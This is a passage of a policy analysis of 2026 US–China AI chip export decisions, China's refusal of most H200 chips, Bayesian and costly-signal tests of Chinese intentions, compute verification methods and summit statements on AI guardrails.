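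So the main tightening of 2026 came about in good part because of a scandal in California and a quarrel in the cabinet. Chinese leaders who read the American press would have had little reason to see it as a deliberate response to anything they had done.

### How the predictions fared

The hawks were right that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips, but wrong about how much their government would let them buy. Companies ordered millions of Nvidia chips, and the price of an H200 server tripled, but China did not gain quickly from licensed H200s. Whether large sales would have transformed Chinese AI is still untested, though calculations based on the cap suggest that they would have helped a great deal.

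When few chips arrived, some hawks narrowed their claim. In July, *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued that even small sales were a serious risk. A shipment of 10,000 H200s would help the company that received it, but it would fall far short of the decisive transfer that hawks had predicted. The largest models already used tens or hundreds of thousands of newer chips in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins.

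The prediction that the sales would make China dependent on Nvidia did worse. The Chinese government refused most of the chips, and Alibaba launched its own high-end AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E. Lutnick and Huang had underestimated how far Beijing would go to prevent dependence, even though Beijing had already publicly committed to self-reliance. They were partly right about Chinese companies, which still prefer Nvidia and its software, as the large order for graphics cards shows.

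ITIF had a better argument for the sales than the claim that they would keep China dependent on American chips. After China banned purchases of the H20, ITIF pointed out that an American ban had been doing what Beijing wanted, by reserving the Chinese market for Chinese chips. But when Beijing decides which chips to ban, it can let in those it most needs and keep out those that would compete with Huawei's, which it can't do under an American ban. ITIF also claimed that China had computing power to spare, which is hard to reconcile with the tripling in the price of H200 servers.

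The prediction of lower tension has little support. The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia in the same month that Trump allowed the H20 sales. After he offered the H200, a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily said a temporary loosening could not repair the distrust caused by erratic American policy. In January, a foreign ministry spokesperson was still calling American chip policy coercive. The trade truce did last through 2026, but it began before the H200 offer. The Commerce Department was also holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, which might have done more to preserve the truce. An advocate of restraint can fairly object that an offer accompanied by talk of addiction was hardly a serious attempt at reassurance.

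Phillips-Robins' prediction of a trickle of sales came closest to what happened. He expected this mainly because Washington would ration licences, though he also saw early signs that Beijing would limit purchases. Horowitz thought China might reject the H200 and then demand Blackwells. So far, China has rejected the H200 but has not demanded Blackwells.

### Ambition or fear of a cut-off

Wang and Delach's survey of Chinese commentary, much of it from state media, helps explain the refusal. Some writers wanted the chips because a shortage of computing power was holding Chinese AI back. Others warned that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, as it had with the H20 in April 2025, and that American chips might contain back doors. They also worried that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers when those companies most needed them, and that Chinese engineers would become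 dependent on CUDA.

A frightened government would take these warnings seriously and accept slower progress for a few years so that no foreign president could shut down its data centres. On this account, the refusal supports the restraint reading, since China had learned from American controls not to rely on American goods.

An ambitious government would act on the same warnings. If it planned to dominate AI, or to take Taiwan by force, it would first need a supply of chips that its main opponent could not interrupt. It might also refuse the H200 because it expected Huawei to catch up soon. The exceptions Beijing made don't help us choose between these explanations. It reportedly let companies buy some H200s to train models while steering them towards Chinese chips for everyday use. A government might do that to limit its dependence, or to use the best hardware for the most advanced models.

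China's refusal of the chips is evidence against one version of the hawkish reading, in which its government expected superintelligence within two years and meant to build it first. Such a government would not have left 600,000 useful chips in Hong Kong. In this case China behaved as if it had time, though it may still be ambitious.

Other influences make the refusal hard to interpret. China had been under American chip controls since 2022, so its response in 2026 cannot show how it would have treated a supplier that had never cut it off. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers stood to gain if Beijing turned away H200s, so officials may have been protecting an industry without any larger strategy. Chinese negotiators were discussing tariffs and rare earths with Washington at the time, which gave them a reason not to look eager for American chips. The 25 per cent charge and the State Department's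 delays also made the H200 less attractive.

### Whether the sales were appeasement

A concession counts as accommodation only if its purpose is to reduce conflict or a shared danger. The H20 decision qualifies if it helped to secure rare earths, as Lutnick said, but not if there was no such exchange, as Bessent said. The administration presented the H200 decision as commerce. Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Washington got no visible promise from China in return. But AsiaOne refers to a licensing agreement that the two governments had negotiated, and Trump may have wanted both the revenue and a friendlier Xi.

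The official motive should not decide whether the charge of appeasement applies, because a chip is just as useful to an adversary if the seller only wanted money. Britain sold the Nene engine to the Soviet Union largely for commercial reasons, and it still powered Soviet fighters. A critic may therefore apply the rest of the charge to the H200 even if the sale was purely commercial.

On the evidence to early December 2026, the appeasement charge fails. Nobody has shown that the sale made China bolder, and the chips that arrived added little to its power. A firmer policy would probably still have been somewhat better. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the autumn quarter, so refusing them would have cost the company little. Washington would also not have had to justify the sales to Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies have given up Chinese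 sales at Washington's request.

That verdict rests on a Chinese decision that American officials did not plan or control. Trump offered perhaps a million chips with nothing visible in return, and Beijing turned most of them away. Hawks can reasonably call the offer reckless. If Beijing lets the chips in Hong Kong cross the border, the sale will have made China materially stronger, and whether it was appeasement will then depend mainly on China's aims.

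## Choosing evidence that separates the two readings

China's refusal of most H200 chips is weak evidence of what it wants, because a frightened government and an ambitious one would both have had reason to refuse them. Much of the evidence people cite about China has the same problem. A fact that fits the hawkish reading is no reason to believe that reading if it fits the restraint reading equally well.

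### Predicting before acting

One remedy is to write down, before Washington acts, how likely each possible Chinese response would be under each reading. Only a response that is more likely under one reading than the other should change anyone's mind, and a bigger difference should change it more. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds in favour of the hawkish reading are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the response under that reading, divided by its probability under the restraint reading.

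Suppose someone thinks the hawkish and restraint readings are equally likely, and China then builds up its arms. The chance of a buildup might be 80 per cent if the hawkish reading is right and 70 per cent if the restraint reading is, since frightened states arm too. All the chances here are invented to show the method. The odds become 8 to 7, so belief in the hawkish reading rises from 50 to 53 per cent. The buildup may be a good reason to buy defences, but it gives almost no evidence about motive.

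Suppose the United States asks China to accept intrusive inspection of its AI data centres. Acceptance might have a 5 per cent chance under the hawkish reading and a 30 per cent chance under the restraint reading. If the two readings start out equally likely, acceptance shifts the odds to 1 to 6, and belief in the hawkish reading falls from 50 to 14 per cent. Refusal raises it only to 58 per cent, because refusal was likely under both readings, at 95 and 70 per cent.

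Acceptance moves belief much further than refusal because, although unlikely on either reading, it is six times less likely on the hawkish one. Refusal is likely on both readings, so it does little to separate them. The person in the example should give acceptance only a 17.5 per cent chance. Weighted by probability, the large fall in their belief in the hawkish reading after an acceptance exactly offsets the small rise after a refusal. Anyone who expects the test to make them more hawkish on average should already hold a more hawkish view.

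For decades the Soviet Union refused on-site inspection of its weapons, calling it a cover for spying. Americans learned little from this, because a weak and frightened Soviet Union would have refused too. They learned much more when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Three refusals from China would raise belief to 71 per cent if each were separate evidence, but they probably wouldn't be. A government that turns inspectors away out of a habit of secrecy will do so every time, so the second and third refusals would add little to the first.

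People who begin far apart will still disagree after a test, though they should move in the same direction. If China accepted inspection, a hawk who had been 90 per cent sure of the hawkish reading should drop to 60, and an advocate of restraint who had put it at 20 per cent should drop to 4. The calculation assumes that only one reading can be true, but a government can be both greedy and afraid. In that case, the result shows which motive mattered more in its decision about inspection.

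### Signals that an ambitious China would not send

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains what kind of act can reassure a suspicious rival. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return a partner's cooperation than exploit it. Such a state can prove that it is trustworthy with a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating.

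In his model, two states first decide whether to cooperate over part of what is at stake, and then over the rest. If the first part is trivial, an untrustworthy state cooperates and waits to cheat when there is more to gain. If it is very large, even a trustworthy state may be too afraid to cooperate. A useful gesture is therefore large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state would.

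Under the trust dilemma's payoffs, a sacrifice by China is not enough to show that it is seeking security. A security-seeking China that won American trust would move from a race, worth 2, to mutual restraint, worth 4. A revisionist China could exploit that trust and get 5, so it would gain 3 from being trusted, while the security-seeking one would gain only 2. If a gesture lowered either one's payoff by 2.5, only the revisionist would make it. The gesture has to hurt a revisionist more than a security-seeker. Inspection might do that, because a government with a secret project would lose the project as well as some privacy.

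But a frightened China might value that privacy at more than 2, especially if it expected the inspectors' notes to reach American military planners. So even on the restraint reading, the chance of acceptance in the example is only 30 per cent.

Kydd applied his theory to the Cold War and concluded that Western mistrust of the Soviet Union was largely justified at the start, whereas advocates of restraint usually draw a different lesson from that period. He also credited costly signals with ending the mistrust, because a leader who planned to expand would hardly have given up so much. Under the 1987 treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million men, and the following year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

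In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a way to start such a process. A government announces a small conciliatory step, invites the other side to reply however it chooses, and carries out the step on schedule. It makes each step easy to check and keeps enough weapons to defend itself throughout. If the other side replies, the government takes a larger step next.

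President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States would conduct no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries conducted none. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. Osgood's method can't fully explain the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments only eight months before the speech.

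Osgood's early steps can help start a conversation, but they reveal little about motives because an ambitious rival can match them without giving up much. He also wanted a government to continue for a while even if the rival did not respond, which a hawk would call gradual appeasement. A test of China's aims can keep his small beginnings and published schedule, but the steps must grow until an ambitious rival would be unwilling to match them, as Kydd requires, and the test needs a rule for when to stop.

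### What inspectors could check

Washington can check some things without Chinese help. Satellites can photograph large data centres and the power and cooling equipment around them, though they can't count the chips inside. American and British testers can examine any model a Chinese company releases publicly, as they did with Kimi K3.

Other methods are technically simple but need China's consent. Inspectors could visit a declared data centre, count its chips and record their serial numbers. A computer at a known place can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to provide some form of location tracking, which would show that a chip was still in Malaysia, for example, but not what it was being used for.

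No country has a proven way to show a rival what its chips are computing without exposing its secrets. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's records to see whether it had trained the model it declared. The proposal would work only if both governments trusted the chips' built-in software and the inspectors knew about every large stock of chips, including smuggled ones.

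Promises about weapons are even harder to check. A programmer can change a drone's software so that it no longer waits for a human order, and the drone will look the same. No inspector can prove that a government has reported all its AI accidents. But the United States could compare Chinese reports with accidents it already knew about from other sources. If China reported those promptly, its other reports would deserve more trust.

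Given consent, countries could fairly soon check compliance with an agreement on the size or number of data centres. They could not as soon check a ban on self-improving AI that allowed other uses of the same chips, and diplomats who promised such a ban in 2026 would be relying on methods that engineers have yet to prove.

### A staged offer

Such a test might begin with rented computing power. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre abroad needs a licence to rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H200s provide. Suppose the Commerce Department licensed one American-run centre in Singapore to rent Chinese companies twice that amount for six months. China would gain less than a sixth of the computing power that a single Chinese internet company had received in licensed H200s. The chips would stay in Singapore, and Washington could end the rental in a day.

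The United States would say at the start that, in return, it expected China to let a joint team count the chips in one Chinese data centre of similar size within the six months. If China did, the next stage would cover a bigger centre and last longer, and a later stage would cap the size of training projects in both countries, with inspectors in each. If the deadline passed without a count, the licence would lapse, and Washington would make no similar offer for a year.

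The penalty should be certain and mild. If the United States threatened heavy tariffs, China might refuse out of resentment, and the refusal would reveal even less about its aims than usual.

China would give up fairly little by agreeing to a count at one site. Perhaps a revisionist China would agree 20 per cent of the time and a security-seeking one 45 per cent, so agreement would lower belief in the hawkish reading from 50 per cent to 31 per cent. The first stage would mostly show whether the arrangement worked, for example whether China admitted the team on time and whether the team's count matched the declared number. The later stages would separate the readings better but put more at risk. A hawk could support the first stage without accepting the rest.

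### Observations worth waiting for

The table gives invented chances for five things China might do. The last two columns again start from even odds and show how strongly someone should then believe the hawkish reading. Readers who disagree with a figure can replace it and redo the calculation.

| What China might do | Chance on the hawkish reading | Chance on the restraint reading | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
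|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a serious AI incident that Washington had not discovered | 15%, because it would reveal a weakness | 35%, because a warning reduces a shared danger | 30% | 57% |
| Admit inspectors to its largest data centres | 5%, because they might find a secret project | 30%, because it fears exposure but gains from mutual limits | 14% | 58% |
| Declare that humans must control military AI | 70%, because words cost little | 85%, because it also wants the rule | 45% | 67% |
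| Demand more in the same field after American pressure eases | 40%, because it sees an opening | 15%, because it feels safer | 73% | 41% |
| Accept a limit that binds it most, in a technology where it leads | 10%, because the lead is the aim | 40%, because it wants others to accept limits too | 20% | 60% |

Declarations about military AI reverse the usual pattern. Nearly any government would make one, so the informative event would be a refusal.

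American pressure eased when Trump offered the H200, and China has so far not demanded Blackwell chips. On these figures, the absence of that demand lowers belief in the hawkish reading to 41 per cent. Someone who shares Doshi's view that China is using the truce to gain time would put the chance of an early demand well below 40 per cent, so its absence should change their belief less.

The most revealing test would be how China behaved with a lead in AI, but by then the United States would have lost the advantage it was trying to protect. China's behaviour in rare earths, where it already leads, is a partial substitute. Its 2025 controls each followed a new American measure, so they fit both readings. If China gave up the power to cut off supplies, under an agreement that others could check, that would be the kind of behaviour the last row describes.

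### What the two governments agreed

Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed, in their countries' first joint statement on the subject, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that policy for its own forces in 2022, and the statement included no way to check compliance. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so an ambitious Chinese government would have agreed almost as readily as a frightened one. AI officials from the two countries had met in Geneva that May, but they held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

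Talks on AI resumed under Trump. South China Morning Post (2026) reported after the May summit in Beijing that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI. But when Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the summit, he found that Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

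At the September summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and agreed to establish a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gives the same three points in *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

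The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement over the name is trivial, but it shows that the White House announced an agreement that Beijing declined to confirm.

The two sides also want to talk about different things. Bessent suggested that the dialogue might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Yeni Şafak also reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules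 and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Bessent's list is closer to a problem that two governments could work on together. China's proposal would give it a larger part in writing the world's rules. A revisionist state would want that, but so would a state that disliked living under American rules.

The AI dialogue is part of the US-China trade talks. Bessent leads it with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and they held a first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men have their leaders' attention, which helps, but a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could close the channel when it is needed. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

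In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would be useful, but much less so than letting the other side test a model. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University doubts that the channel will be much use, because China finds it hard to share information and to communicate in a crisis. In September, he thought the best available outcome was that each country would better understand the other's position on safety (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, *Triumph or Procrastination?*, 2026).

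### The claims made after Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same sentence he narrowed this to "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Either version would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

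The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep it "under human control", quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quoted passage does not mention armed forces. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. Until China confirms the wording, Americans should not treat the promise as a Chinese commitment or accuse China of breaking it.

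Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement surprised people because Trump had been resisting limits. In September, Xi had called for safeguards at the White House while Trump opposed curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They had taken the same positions in Shenzhen a day before the announcement, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

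China has been asking for rules, and the United States has been reluctant. Because China is behind in AI, its support for limits is weak evidence of peaceful aims. But if China has agreed to joint guardrails, as Trump says, it was hardly giving in to American pressure.

In the table, a declaration like the one in Lima lowers belief in the hawkish reading from 50 to 45 per cent. Suppose China also accepted an incident channel and agreed in principle to guardrails, and that each step had an 80 per cent chance under the hawkish reading and a 90 per cent chance under the restraint reading. Treated as separate evidence, all three together would lower belief in the hawkish reading to 39 per cent. But they are much the same act repeated, a promise to talk or to hold a principle, so belief should stay at about 45 per cent.

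The two governments have announced nothing that requires China to admit inspectors, give up chips or reveal secrets, and there is no public sign that the United States has asked for these things. As far as the public record shows, then, China has neither made nor refused a concession of this kind. Hawks can't count the absence of inspections as a refusal until Washington has proposed them.

The fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, could provide better evidence about which reading is right. If China accepts guardrails that specify a kind of system, a limit and a way to check that limit, that will be stronger evidence than all the statements since 2024. Another general text would not help decide between the two readings.

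### How the test can go wrong

People on both sides can explain away results they dislike. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators decided in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared it was losing the race. Bresnick says China suspects that American talk of safety is a way to keep it in second place. Americans do the same when they treat Chinese support for limits as preparation for cheating.

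Writing down the chances first makes it harder to treat any Chinese response as confirmation, because the chances that China accepts an offer and that it refuses must add up to 100 per cent. A hawk who says a scheming China would accept inspection 90 per cent of the time is giving refusal a 10 per cent chance, and has to become less hawkish if China refuses. The same applies to an advocate of restraint who blames every refusal on American hostility. If a frightened China would almost always refuse, its refusals can't be evidence of ambition, but Washington also has little hope of an agreement with a frightened China.

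An offer can also be too small to provide useful evidence. Hardly any government would turn down a telephone line, so China's agreement to the incident channel shows little about its aims. Such offers are harmless as long as nobody treats their acceptance as proof of good faith and moves straight to a large one. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, expected after the May summit that future talks would be about "testing commitments" and limiting risks (*Predictability Without Breakthrough*, 2026). That is sensible, but a commitment has to require giving something up before anyone can test it.

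A patient rival can cooperate until it is stronger. If the chance that a revisionist China would accept inspection to gain trust were 25 per cent rather than 5 per cent, acceptance would lower belief in the hawkish reading only to 45 per cent. Larger steps help because a government that is pretending has to give up more. They don't remove the commitment problem, which arises even with a sincere government. A staged plan should therefore never risk more on one step than the United States could bear to lose, however well the earlier steps went.

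American reversals could also make China's response harder to interpret. In one week of November, the United States tightened its controls on rented chips, warned against regulating AI and promised joint guardrails. That week Trump also told Fox News that he might let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA, and then told reporters he would accept selling it no chips at all. A Chinese official would find it difficult to predict American behaviour from these statements. If China then ignored an American offer, it might have doubted that the offer would last.

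The midterm elections have made American offers less reliable. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he promised. If Congress or the Commerce Department withdrew an offer before its deadline, the test would end with no result, and China would have one more reason to distrust the next offer. An offer that needs only a six-month licence is less likely to be withdrawn than a treaty. But Bessent and Lutnick would both have to leave the licence in place for six months, and they have disagreed about chips for much of the year.
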